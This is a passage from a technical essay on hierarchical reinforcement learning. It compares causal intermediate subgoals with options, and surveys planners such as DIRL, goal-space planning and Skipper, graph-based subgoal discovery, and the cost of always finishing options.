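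HRC has to learn whether the open door depends on the lamp or the key, and it can do so only if the robot can also switch on the lamp without taking the key. Otherwise the fitted rule may keep either one as the parent of the open door. How much an agent can learn about causes in this way depends on which things it can change separately.

HRC's interventions also differ from setting a variable by hand. Khorasani and colleagues count a subgoal that the agent reliably achieves as a variable set to 1, but achieving it also changes other things. Suppose stone and iron both lie in a cave, and a bare-handed agent can collect either. After fetching stone, the agent is in the cave, where its random actions often turn up iron. Iron may then appear from the records to require stone, when it only requires being in the cave. Giving the agent a stone at the start would not make it more likely to find iron.

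Demin and Ponomaryov do not claim to find causes. Their test compares success rates in the agent's history. It resembles the definition of a probability-raising cause, but it covers one history instead of every policy, and the lamp would pass it. Causal capacity measures how much the future can still vary from a given point. It does not take the final goal into account, so it can't show whether the key or the lamp leads to success.

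An arrow in HRC's graph means that the parent goal is required for the child, or is one of several alternative requirements. It does not mean that achieving the parent makes success more likely under every policy, so "wood → pickaxe" alone does not show that getting wood is a good idea.

### When nobody supplies the variables

CDHRL and HRC learn which intermediate goals depend on which, but both start from variables that the environment provides, such as the amount of wood the agent has in 2D-Minecraft. If the input is only pixels from a camera, such variables must first be extracted. Peng and colleagues point to existing methods that extract separate factors from images, and Khorasani and colleagues suggest a similar step as an extension of their work.

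Learned factors can be good enough for control without being useful as explanations. A listener can't understand "It is trying to change factor 17 from 0 to 1" without knowing what factor 17 stands for, and it may not stand for anything simple. For example, if the factor is 1 when the robot either holds a key or stands near the door, the robot can achieve this subgoal without a key, so calling the subgoal "get the key" would be wrong.

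Leaving variables out has a similar effect. When Khorasani and colleagues removed 20% of the variables from 2D-Minecraft, the targeted version of HRC performed only slightly worse. But a missing variable can't appear in any explanation. If an agent makes sticks from wood and a pickaxe from sticks, and the variable for sticks is missing, the best available graph has an arrow directly from wood to pickaxe. The pickaxe does depend on wood, but a person following the graph would not know to make the wood into sticks first.

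Causal capacity doesn't need named variables, but it does need a measure of distance, and choosing that measure raises the same question. In the experiments, distance was spatial, so the subgoals were places that anyone could find on a floor plan. Under a purely spatial measure, picking up a key would never count as a change, because the robot is in the same place whether or not it holds the key.

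Object-centred world models could provide variables from images. Such a model divides a scene into objects, gives each one its own properties, and predicts how the objects move and affect each other. Each change belongs to a particular object, so a person can look at that object and try to name the change, for instance "the key is now in the gripper". The model can also apply what it has learned about one key to another, where HRC would need a separate variable and separate experiments for each. But somebody still has to check that the model's objects match the ones people see.

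## Planning through several intermediate goals

A subgoal graph shows which intermediate goals an agent must reach before others. To turn the graph into a plan, a planner also needs the probability that the agent will get from each subgoal to the next, and a way to compare routes.

### The product rule for a chain

The product rule for one intermediate state extends to several. Suppose the agent has to visit the states $z_1, z_2, \dots, z_n$ in that order and then reach the goal. Let $p_1$ be its best chance of reaching $z_1$ from the start, $p_2$ its best chance of reaching $z_2$ from $z_1$, and so on, up to $p_{n+1}$ for the last leg to the goal. The best chance of completing the chain is

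$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{n+1}.$$

This follows from applying the single-state rule to $z_1$, then to $z_2$ in the smaller problem that starts at $z_1$, and so on to the end.

When a subgoal is a condition that covers several states, the product is exact if the chance of completing the rest of the chain is the same from each of those states. "Have a key" does not meet this requirement, because the steel key is more likely to open the door. The product still leaves out any successes that bypass the chain.

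Suppose a robot can cross a warehouse by a northern route with two checkpoints or a southern route with one.

| Route | Legs | Chance of success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Three at 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.316 |
| South | Two at 0.85 | 0.7225 | 0.325 |

The northern route succeeds about 6.5 more times in 1,000 attempts. The southern plan is shorter to state, and choosing it costs very little.

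### Finding the best route

The last column of the table lets a planner use ordinary route-finding software, which adds up distances. Logarithms turn the product of the legs' success probabilities into a sum, so the planner gives a leg with success probability $p$ the length $-\ln p$. A certain leg has length 0, a leg with probability 0.9 has length 0.105, and an impossible leg has infinite length. The shortest route is the one most likely to succeed.

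Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, works here because no edge weight is negative. It repeatedly takes the unprocessed subgoal with the lowest total weight from the start and checks whether going through it gives a route with lower total weight to any of its neighbours. This avoids listing every route, which matters because the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of subgoals.

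To keep explanations short, a planner can add a fixed penalty for each leg. In the warehouse, any penalty above about 0.009 makes the planner prefer the southern route. A penalty of 0.009 means accepting a 0.9% relative reduction in the chance of success to remove one subgoal.

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, use logarithmic edge weights in a learning method called DIRL. In one example, an agent in a nine-room building has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. The task description gives a graph with two routes, but it doesn't show that no path leads directly from the bottom-right room to the top-right one. DIRL learns this by training a separate neural network for each edge of the graph and measuring how often it succeeds. It trains an edge's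 network only when Dijkstra's algorithm needs that edge's weight, which avoids training on edges that no promising route uses.

If the chosen route has total cost $c$, the plan succeeds with probability at least $e^{-c}$. The actual probability may be higher, because a run that strays from the route may still complete the task another way.

DIRL's subgoals are regions, so a leg's chance of success depends on where the agent enters the region. DIRL therefore trains and measures each leg from the places where the earlier legs leave the agent. This makes the cost of the chosen route accurate, but doesn't guarantee that the route is the best. A graph of the locked room needs a separate node for each key instead of a single node for "have a key". The total costs are then 0.33 for steel and 0.56 for brass, and the planner chooses correctly. Junges and Spaan avoid the difficulty by studying models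 in which every part has a single entry state.

### Errors over a long chain

If an agent completes each of ten legs with probability 0.95, it completes all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. To complete all ten with probability 0.9, it needs a success rate of about 0.99 on each leg.

Errors in the estimates also compound. If a planner estimates the chance of success on each of ten legs at 0.97 when it is really 0.95, it predicts a success rate of 0.74 for the whole route, but the actual rate is 0.60. The planner is also likely to pick a route whose chances it has overestimated, because it favors routes with high estimates.

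Replanning after each leg helps if a failed leg leaves the agent in a state from which it can continue. If the agent could retry each failed leg once with the same chance of success, each leg would succeed with probability $1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$, and all ten with probability 0.975. Replanning also lets the agent use what it has learned along the way. After reaching "have a key", for instance, it can check which key it has and pick the door that key opens most reliably. In the locked room, replanning can't rescue a failed attempt because any failure is final.

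The essay *Hierarchical planning* describes an agent that replans after every movement. To get groceries, it makes a coarse plan that starts with "go to the store", then repeatedly breaks down the nearest step until it reaches a single movement. After making that movement, it returns to the coarse plan and starts again. If its bicycle light stops working on the way, the next plan can include buying batteries. The agent never has to decide at home what to do if the peanut butter is on the third shelf, but it plans far more often than an agent that replans only at subgoals.

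### Order and alternatives

Achieving one subgoal can undo another. Suppose the robot needs both hands for the trolley and one hand to turn the key. If it fetches the trolley first, it has to let go to open the door. "Door open" should therefore come before "holding the trolley", even though neither subgoal requires the other.

Classical planning, the branch of AI that assumes actions have certain effects, has a theory of such orders. In this theory, a landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every successful plan. Landmarks resemble bottleneck states, but they describe one condition instead of a complete state. That condition can include alternatives. If the locked room had no window, "has the steel key or the brass key" would be a landmark, although neither "has the steel key" nor "has the brass key" would be one by itself.

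Some orders between landmarks are necessary. For example, the robot must have a key just before it unlocks the door. Others, such as the order between the door and the trolley, are only reasonable, which means that an agent that achieved the later landmark first would have to undo it to achieve the earlier one.

In general, deciding whether a fact is a landmark is as hard as solving the planning problem. Planners therefore use a simplified task in which actions never undo anything. If the simplified task can't be solved without the fact, neither can the real task. This check is fast and never produces a false landmark, but it misses some true ones.

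A reward machine expresses an ordered task in a form that a learning agent can use. It consists of stages, events that move the task from one stage to another, and a reward for each move. A machine for the locked room might look like this:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | The robot gets a key | Has a key | 0 |
| No key | The robot climbs in | Inside | 0 |
| Has a key | The robot drops the key | No key | 0 |
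| Has a key | The robot goes through the door | Inside | 0 |
| Inside | The robot takes the box | Finished | 1 |

The agent chooses each action based on both the stage and the state of the world. The stage serves as the agent's memory. For the guard robot in the corridor, it would record whether the robot had already checked the storeroom.

Alternatives only need extra rows. Subgoals that the agent may achieve in any order need a larger machine, with a stage for every combination of subgoals achieved so far. Collecting wood and stone in any order needs four stages, and collecting ten such items needs 1,024.

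Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DIRL with several other algorithms, including two that learn from reward machines, on five increasingly long tasks in a 16-room building. The other algorithms failed on every task after the second. DIRL learned good policies for all five, and the training it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. They think the reward-machine learners probably failed because they had the stages but no planner to choose a route through them. The comparison is dated, since it used the learners of 2021.

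### Goal-space planning

DIRL needs somebody to write out the task. Lo, Roice and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, start instead from an unordered set of subgoals and let the planner find the best route. For each pair of nearby subgoals $g$ and $g'$, the agent learns the expected discounted reward on the way, $r(g, g')$, and the expected discount on arrival, $\Gamma(g, g')$. The discount is low if $g'$ is far away or hard to reach. The planner then applies the Bellman equation with subgoals in place of states:

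$$v(g) = \max_{g'} \big[ r(g, g') + \Gamma(g, g')\, v(g') \big].$$

If the only reward comes at the end, the value of a route is the product of its discounts multiplied by the final reward.

In a grid of four rooms, the subgoals were the four doorways and the goal. In PinBall, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, they were small circular regions. Each region covers many states because it includes every speed the ball might have, and a fast ball may have different prospects from a slow one. The method averages over these states, assuming they are similar enough for this to do little harm.

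The agent uses the subgoals' values as a potential for reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. It doesn't have to travel through the subgoals. When Lo and colleagues made agents rely on the subgoal values alone, the agents learned much more slowly or settled on a worse policy.

With goal-space planning, agents came close to their best performance within about 100 episodes in PinBall and 75 in a simpler version without speeds. Without planning, the same learner took much longer but eventually found paths of similar length. The method still worked with errors of up to 20% in parts of its models, but not with very poor models. Models trained for two passes over the data led to a bad policy. With four passes, the agent reached the goal ten times faster, and training the models sixteen times longer than that made no difference by episode 500.

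Subgoal placement also mattered. In a version of the four rooms with two routes to the goal, agents whose subgoals lay only on the slightly longer route settled on that route. The shaping theorem still held, but these agents didn't explore enough to correct the initial bias. When the researchers put lava on the shorter route, agents with subgoals along the longer one switched to it fastest. These experiments predate 2025 and used small simulated worlds, but the lesson about placement doesn't depend on the size of the model.

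### Skipper and impossible subgoals

*Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Alver et al., 2023) presents Skipper, a planner that generates its own subgoals, called checkpoints. A neural network proposes 32 states that might occur in the current maze, and Skipper keeps 12 that are well spread out, including the goal. It then estimates the distance between each pair and removes links longer than eight steps, because its low-level policy often fails beyond that range. Skipper finds the best route through the resulting graph and heads for the first checkpoint on it. It plans again when it arrives or after eight steps.

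The value of a route depends on the product of its legs' discounts, as in goal-space planning. Zhao and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimates cause only proportionate errors in the plan's value, but the multiplier can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the highest possible value. At the discount factor used in their experiments, 0.99, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, and the proof requires the errors in the discounts to be far below 0.0001.

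In practice, Skipper worked with much rougher estimates. Agents trained on 50 mazes of 12 × 12 cells, with lava that ended the run, and then faced new mazes with more or less lava. In the new mazes, Skipper reached the goal significantly more often than two earlier subgoal planners, LEAP and Director, and a learner that didn't plan. That learner caught up only when it trained on a different maze in every episode. The best version of Skipper built a new graph each time it replanned, probably because this kept it from getting stuck with a bad set of checkpoints.

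These checkpoints make poor explanations because the network proposes them at random, without favouring the states that matter for a plan. Zhao and colleagues consider this a major weakness of the method.

Some proposed checkpoints are impossible states. In one run, Skipper's distance estimates placed one such state close to every other state. The goal was at least 17 steps away, but the planner's estimate was 2.2 steps because its route went through that state.

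*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies unreachable intermediate goals in a game where the agent needs a sword and a shield to defeat a monster. The agent can't drop either item, so once it has the sword, it can't return to a state where it has only the shield, and a plan that passes through such a state will fail. About 3% of the states that Skipper's network proposed were impossible, and about 5% were possible but no longer reachable.

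Even such low rates add up over a chain. If a planner picked three of these states at random, 22% of its chains would include at least one state that the agent couldn't reach. A planner that searches for short routes may do worse, because it is more likely to select routes that look short but that the agent can't follow.

Zhao and colleagues added a second network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach each proposed state and rejects those the agent is unlikely to reach. The agent's records contain only states it has reached, so ordinary training would not be enough. They therefore took a quarter of the training examples from the proposals and another quarter from other episodes of the same task. With this filter, Skipper chose significantly fewer unreachable checkpoints and succeeded more often in new mazes.

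### Strict Subgoal Execution

A subgoal can also be reachable in principle but beyond the agent's present skill. In *Strict Subgoal Execution*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) train the higher level of their agent to avoid such subgoals. The higher level may choose any point on the map as a subgoal. Dijkstra's algorithm finds a path to that point over a grid of waypoints, and the lower level follows the path. If the agent doesn't arrive, the training episode ends and the higher level gets no reward for the choice, though the method gives separate credit for the last waypoint the agent reached. Many earlier methods, including HER, treat the outcome of a failed run as if it had been the goal. This is useful for learning to move, but it keeps the higher level from learning that its subgoal was a bad choice.

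The planner also learns to avoid places where the agent often fails. If $d$ is the estimated length of an edge and $\rho$ is the share of visits to the area around its end point that belonged to failed episodes, the new cost in most of the tasks is

$$d \times \max(1,\ 5\rho).$$

An edge of length 10 that leads to an area with a failure ratio of 0.4 has a weight of 20, so the agent takes a safe detour of length 15 instead. If there is no detour, the agent still takes the risky edge.

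The lowest-cost path may not be the one most likely to succeed, because this cost is not a logarithm of a probability. A ratio of 0.2 or less adds nothing to the cost. If the agent's true failure rate were 10% on each of ten edges, it would complete the path only 35% of the time, yet the planner would add nothing to the path's cost for this risk.

The higher level's discount factor of 0.4 favours plans with few subgoals, because each extra decision cuts the value of a later reward by 60%. The two-leg route through the warehouse would score $0.4 \times 0.7225 = 0.289$ and the three-leg route $0.16 \times 0.729 = 0.117$. A cut of just 0.9% was enough to put the two-leg route ahead. Such heavy discounting suits an agent that can travel to any point in one leg, but in other settings it could favour a short, unreliable plan.

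Hwang and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated robot tasks, seven in mazes and two with an arm. The table shows how many training episodes each method needed to reach a 60% success rate on two of the maze tasks. BEAG and NGTE are graph planners from 2024, and BEAG has no higher level to choose subgoals.

| Task | Strict Subgoal Execution | BEAG | NGTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through a narrow gap | 432 | 425 | 726 |
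| Get a key, then reach the goal | 1,658 | Failed | Failed |

In the task with the gap, the new method needed about as many episodes as BEAG, and each episode took slightly less time (5.9 seconds against 6.5). The new method did better when the agent had to fetch something before going to the goal. In a harder task with two keys, the agent learned after about 3 million steps to finish in three high-level decisions: get one key, get the other and go to the goal. When the researchers went back to recording failures as successes at other goals, the agent never learned this task.

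A person could easily follow that three-part plan, but the designers had supplied part of it. They rewarded the agent for collecting each key in the right order and included a flag in its state for each key it had. The experiment shows that the agent can find a route through rewarded subgoals, which is easier than discovering that keys matter.

### When splitting a problem saves work

Wen and colleagues worked out in 2020 what kind of structure makes a hierarchy efficient. According to the summary in *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they divide an MDP's states into parts and count the states in the largest part, the exit states through which the agent leaves one part for another, and the different kinds of part. Two parts are of the same kind if their states can be matched one to one so that all transition probabilities and rewards agree. A hierarchy saves the most work when all three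 numbers are small compared with the total number of states.

For example, a building of 100 × 100 cells can be divided into 100 rooms of 10 × 10 cells. Value iteration on the whole building takes about 200 rounds over 10,000 cells, since the longest route has about 200 steps. Finding the best way to one exit of one room takes about 20 rounds over 100 cells.

| Method | Approximate number of cell updates |
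|---|---|
| Solve the whole building at once | 2,000,000 |
| Split it into 100 different rooms with 4 doors each | 800,000 |
| Split it into 100 identical rooms with 4 doors each | 8,000 |
| Split it into 100 different areas, open on all sides, with 40 exits each | 8,000,000 |

With four doors per room, planning the route from door to door adds only a few thousand updates. The room with the goal needs an extra calculation because its rewards differ from those of the other rooms. If the goal moves to another room, the planner can reuse almost everything.

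Planning area by area in the open-plan building takes four times as much work as solving the whole problem directly, because each area has so many exits that the planner spends most of its time on ones the best route never uses. A planner could consider fewer exits, but it might then miss the best route.

Nested repetition can reduce the number of states even more. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a series of small MDPs in which each one runs the previous one twice. An equivalent MDP without a hierarchy needs at least $2^n - 1$ states for a series of $n$ small MDPs, so 20 of them can replace an MDP with more than a million states.

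Intermediate goals are not guaranteed to speed up planning. Lo and colleagues cite proofs that adding extended actions to an MDP doesn't necessarily make it easier to solve, and that finding the extended actions that would help planning most is a hard problem. Searching for good subgoals can take more computation than it saves, especially if the agent will perform the task only once.

### Fast and slow levels

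In all these planners, a subgoal is something the agent tries to reach. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has sketched an account of instrumental goals in which a subgoal can be a pattern of behaviour the agent maintains.

Kosoy's account uses an MDP with slow outer levels and fast inner ones. While the outer state stays the same, the agent takes many steps on the inner level, and the shares of time it spends on each state and action stabilize. The outer level depends only on these shares, so they serve as its actions.

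Suppose a robot in a workshop switches between making parts and servicing the machines. From minute to minute, the choice hardly affects the workshop's condition, but over several months the workshop stays in good order if the robot spends 10% of its time on servicing and deteriorates if it spends less. A planner on the slow level can choose "10% servicing" as an instrumental goal, and a planner on the fast level can look for the most productive routine that achieves it, so neither has to plan every minute of the year.

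A modeller can nest such levels and put independent processes side by side, so a short description can represent exponentially many states. Under some conditions on the rewards, a planner can still find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.

The account doesn't cover every kind of subgoal. In each basic MDP, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent failures like those in the locked room. The inner level also needs enough time to settle before the outer state changes, which rules out subgoals like picking up a key once. It is an open question how much experience an agent would need to learn such a structure for itself.

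## How causal intermediate states compare with options

Planners often treat "go to the next subgoal" as a single step, even if the agent needs many actions to get there. Options make this idea precise. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option is running
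- a termination rule, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

An option for opening a door, for example, can start wherever there is a door, and its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action also counts as an option, one that ends after a single step, so a planner can compare actions and options in the same way.

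Suppose the steel key hangs four cells down the corridor, so that the robot needs four moves and a grab to get it. As an option, "get the steel key" looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Initiation set | Every corridor cell, with no key in hand |
| Policy | Take the shortest path to the key, then grab it |
| Termination rule | Stop if the robot has the key or has failed; otherwise continue |

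### Semi-Markov decision processes

A robot's options take different amounts of time. Getting the key takes five steps, and opening the door takes one. Sutton and colleagues show that an MDP with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), a model in which each choice can last a varying number of steps.

When the agent chooses an option, the state and the option determine the probabilities of what follows, as the state and action do in an MDP. Until the next choice, predicting the agent's next move requires knowing which option it is carrying out as well as its state. A robot in the middle of the corridor, for example, may be on its way to either key.

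To plan with an option $o$, the agent needs to know the expected discounted reward $R(s,o)$ that it collects while the option runs, and where and when the option is likely to end:

$$P(s,o,s') = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(o \text{ ends in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps}).$$

The Bellman equation then has the same form as for single actions:

$$V(s) = \max_o \Big[ R(s,o) + \sum_{s'} P(s,o,s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

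With $\gamma = 0.99$, the five-step option for the steel key has $P = 0.99^5 \times 0.9 \approx 0.856$. Holding the key is worth 0.8, so the option is worth about 0.68.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the gain in speed with a grid of four rooms, where each move went in the intended direction two times in three. They supplied eight options, two per room, for reaching the doorways. With single moves, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per round of value iteration. With the doorway options and a goal in a doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. When the goal was in the middle of a room, none of the options was designed to reach it, so planning also required the single moves. With both, the values were close to correct everywhere by the fourth round.

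This kind of planning finds the best policy that uses only the available options. That policy is optimal overall if the options include every individual action, but may not be otherwise. If the models of the options are correct, the agent achieves the value that the planner calculated. Planners that merge states, for instance by recording either key as just "have a key", generally can't guarantee this.

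### What each description leaves out

An option doesn't include a reason for carrying it out. The three parts of "get the steel key" don't refer to the box, and "get the brass key" and "throw the key away" are also valid options. The planner uses values, which depend on the task, to decide which option is worth taking.

Conversely, the description of a causal intermediate state doesn't include a way to reach it. "Holding the steel key" raises the chance of getting the box, but a quick grab and a careful approach are different options that both end in that state. The description also has no rule for when to give up, whereas an option can end after a fixed number of steps even if it hasn't succeeded.

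The two descriptions are compatible. Sutton and colleagues assume that somebody supplies an option's subgoal, and a causal test is one way to choose it. To train the option, they assign a number to each state where it may end, and the agent learns the policy that maximizes its reward plus this number. For a doorway option, the target doorway gets 1 and the other exits get 0. If the numbers are the continuation values instead, an option for "get a key" avoids the brass-key mistake.

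| | Option | Causal intermediate state |
|---|---|---|
| What is specified | Where to start, how to act and when to stop | A state or set of states, and a test of its effect on the final goal |
| What the agent or analyst learns | The option's policy, where and when it ends, and its value | The chance of success after reaching the state, and the chance to compare it with |
| Optimality guarantee | The best policy that uses the available options | None: reaching the state improves the chance of success, but another route may be better |
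| Reuse across tasks | The policy still works if the goal changes but the environment doesn't | The analyst has to repeat the test for each new goal |
| What a reader learns | What the agent will do, and until when | What the agent needs to bring about, and how much it helps |

The guarantee for options covers only the choice between them. The planner can't fix a poor policy inside an option, and options trained separately for their own subgoals give at best the recursive optimality described earlier.

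Causal intermediate states and options differ in how they can be reused. If the robot's next task is to leave the building, its option for getting the steel key works as well as before, but having the key no longer helps. Options also have limits. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose ready-made skill for opening doors saves it from learning the movements again, but fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

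An option's name also affects whether a reader learns anything from it. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a person can follow "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" more easily than a list of forces at a robot's joints.

### Finding subgoals from the shape of the state space

According to Klissarov and colleagues, researchers still do not agree on what makes a good hierarchy. Many methods search for subgoals using the connections between states, and a small map can show how they work.

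The map has seven places. A, B and C form one room, and an agent can move directly between any two of them. E, F and G form a second room in the same way. The only connection between the rooms is a doorway, D, which is next to C and E.

Suppose an agent in the left room is looking for something at G. It succeeds on three runs: A–C–D–E–G, B–A–C–D–E–F–G and A–B–C–D–E–G. It runs out of time on two others, A–B–C–A and B–C–B–A. The table shows how many runs visit each place, along with two scores explained below.

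| Place | Successful runs | Failed runs | Betweenness | Spectral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.73 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| G | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals*, look for subgoals with a high diverse density, meaning states that lie on many successful paths and few or no failed ones. Here D, E and the goal qualify. States near the start and the goal lie on almost every successful path, so the designer has to exclude them by other means.

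*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) builds a network from the agent's past moves and looks for the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates a starting point from a target. The capacity of the link from one state to another is the share of the agent's departures from the first state that went to the second. If the agent moves at random, the link from C to D has a capacity of 1/3, because C has three neighbours, and the link from D to E has a capacity of 1/2. The smallest cut separating A from G is the link from C to D, and Q-Cut makes D, the state on the far side of the cut, a subgoal.

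It keeps a cut only if the cut divides the map into two sizeable parts with few connections between them. The measure is

$$\frac{\text{states on one side} \times \text{states on the other}}{\text{connections between them}}.$$

The cut between C and D scores 3 × 4 / 1 = 12. Cutting off A alone would score 1 × 6 / 2 = 3.

In a two-room maze, an agent using Q-Cut improved noticeably within two or three episodes, while an earlier method based on how often successful runs visit a state took about 25. Q-Cut can identify a passage that the agent has rarely used, but a method based on visits needs more runs to do so. For buildings with many rooms, Menache and colleagues split the map at each bottleneck they find and search the parts separately.

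**Betweenness.** This score is the average share of shortest paths between other places that go through a given place. In the standard formula, as in JuliaHub's *Centrality Measures*, it is

$$b(v) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s,t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}},$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between $s$ and $t$, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that go through $v$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Leaving out D, the map has 15 pairs of places. Nine of them have one place in each room, and all their shortest paths go through D, so its betweenness is 9/15 = 0.6. For C the count is 8 out of 15. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, propose the score as a generalization of the bottleneck idea and as a guide for designing algorithms that discover skills step by step.

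Spectral methods start from the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each place's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each pair of neighbours. Each eigenvector assigns a value to every place. The most useful one here has the smallest eigenvalue above 0, and its values change as gradually as possible between neighbours.

By symmetry, D has the value 0 and A and B share a value, which we can set to 1. Let $c$ be the value of C and $\lambda$ the eigenvalue. The rows of the matrix for A and C then give

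$$2 - 1 - c = \lambda \quad \text{and} \quad 3c - 2 - 0 = \lambda c.$$

Substituting $c = 1 - \lambda$ gives $\lambda^2 - 4\lambda + 1 = 0$. The smaller solution is $2 - \sqrt{3}$, or about 0.27, so $c$ is about 0.73. The right-hand room has the same values with a minus sign.

*A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado et al., 2017) turns such values into options. The agent's reward for a move is the change in value, and the option ends when the agent can gain nothing more. With the signs reversed, an agent at A gains by going through C, D and E to F or G, so the option takes it through the doorway to the far side of the next room. The option doesn't depend on the task, because the calculation doesn't use the task's reward.

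According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Machado and colleagues observed that some options speed up planning but don't help an agent explore. Their own options helped with exploration because they last for different lengths of time and are easy to chain together. Later methods, including *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023), approximate the eigenvectors with neural networks when there are too many states to list.

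### Doorways without an effect, and causes that are not doorways

Connections between states don't show how reaching a state changes the chance of success. Suppose the box is in a cabinet at G that the robot can open with probability 0.8, and consider only policies that take the shortest route from A. If the floor is dry, the robot always gets to D, so reaching D doesn't change its chance of success and, like the doormat, D isn't a cause of it. If the floor between C and D is wet and the robot falls there one time in ten, reaching D raises the robot's chance of success from 0.72 to 0.8. The map and D's betweenness of 0.6 are the same in both cases.

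A cause can also have zero betweenness. In the locked room, the window leads directly from the start to the box, so the shortest path takes one action and avoids both keys. The steel-key state has a betweenness of 0 but still passes the strict test for a cause.

If states are described in more detail, a key can play the same role in the graph as a doorway. Suppose the state of the seven-place building includes whether the robot holds a key. The graph then has two copies of the building, and the robot can move to the second copy only by picking up the key, so a graph method might choose the key as a subgoal. But an umbrella in the same place would produce an identical graph, so the method couldn't be used to determine which of the two opens the cabinet.

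Diverse density is closer to a causal test because it uses the outcomes of runs. With a dry floor, every failure happens at the cabinet, so failed runs pass through D as often as successful ones, which counts against D. However, a strict version that excludes any state reached in a failed run would also reject the steel key, because some robots get that key and then fail at the door. The causal test allows for such failures because it compares probabilities.

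These methods can still find subgoals that are useful for learning. Doorways help an agent get to unfamiliar parts of the state space, and knowing how to reach them may help in later tasks. But a subgoal used to explain one task needs to help with that task, because someone told that the robot is heading for D will assume that getting there helps.

### The cost of finishing every option

An agent that always finishes an option can miss opportunities along the way. Suppose people sometimes come out of the locked room, and a passing robot can slip in and take the box. The robot gets this chance on one in ten walks to the steel key and on half of walks to the brass key. If it continues to the key, the door is locked again by the time it returns.

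A robot that always finishes its options should choose the steel key, which gives it a 0.72 chance of success. If the robot can switch when somebody opens the door, choosing the steel key succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.748. But it should then choose the brass key instead, because that succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 = 0.785.

Sutton and colleagues give a simple rule for switching options. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and stops if choosing again is better. They prove that this never lowers the expected return, and that it raises the expected return from any state where the agent has some chance of stopping early. The extra computation is small because the agent already has the values from planning.

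In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open area using options that lead to seven landmarks. The trip takes 600 steps if the agent goes all the way to each landmark and 474 if it cuts corners by switching early. The best possible path takes 425. In another example, an agent pushes a weight to a target and has an option that brings the weight to rest halfway. The trip takes more than 200 steps if the weight has to stop there and 121 if the agent can switch before the weight slows down. Wan, Naik and Sutton extend the rule to problems where the agent maximizes its average reward per step in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*.

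### Semi-Markov suboptimality

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the loss from finishing every option into two parts. They call execution semi-Markov when the agent runs each option to its end, and Markov when it chooses again at every step. Execution suboptimality is the loss from running a policy to the end of each option when the agent could switch sooner. Policy suboptimality is the loss from having planned for semi-Markov execution, and it remains even if the agent is later allowed to switch.

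The table shows both losses in the locked room and in a small grid that Liu and Jing work out exactly. In the grid, the agent receives −1 per step and random events can push it off its path.

| How the agent planned | How it acts | Locked room: chance of success | Grid: expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| To finish options | Finishes options | 0.72 | −12 |
| To finish options | Can switch | 0.748 | −11 |
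| To switch | Can switch | 0.785 | −8 |
| To switch | Finishes options | 0.57 | −14 |

In the grid, letting the agent switch saves one step on average, and planning for switching saves three more. An agent that plans to switch but then can't does worst in both examples.

Liu and Jing prove that the four results come in this order in two-level hierarchies if the higher-level policy is optimal for the way it was meant to run and the lower-level policies stay fixed. For deeper hierarchies, they require every choice available to a subtask to be available to the task above it. Without this condition, switching can worsen the result, because subtasks may have different rewards from the main task.

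Letting an agent switch options at every step from the start of training doesn't work well, because long options help it explore. Liu and Jing therefore let the agent finish its options while it gathers experience, but train its higher-level policy as though it could switch at any time. They tested this in the four rooms with two kinds of random event, a slip to a neighbouring cell and a jump to any free cell. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal late in training, with a one-in-three chance of the event on each possible move.

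| Random event | Options | Finishes options | Same policy, can switch | Trained for switching, can switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Jump | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Jump | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Training for switching saved more steps than switching alone in all four cases. The large gain in the first row is partly due to variation among the ordinary policies, which had a standard deviation of 35 steps even when they could switch.

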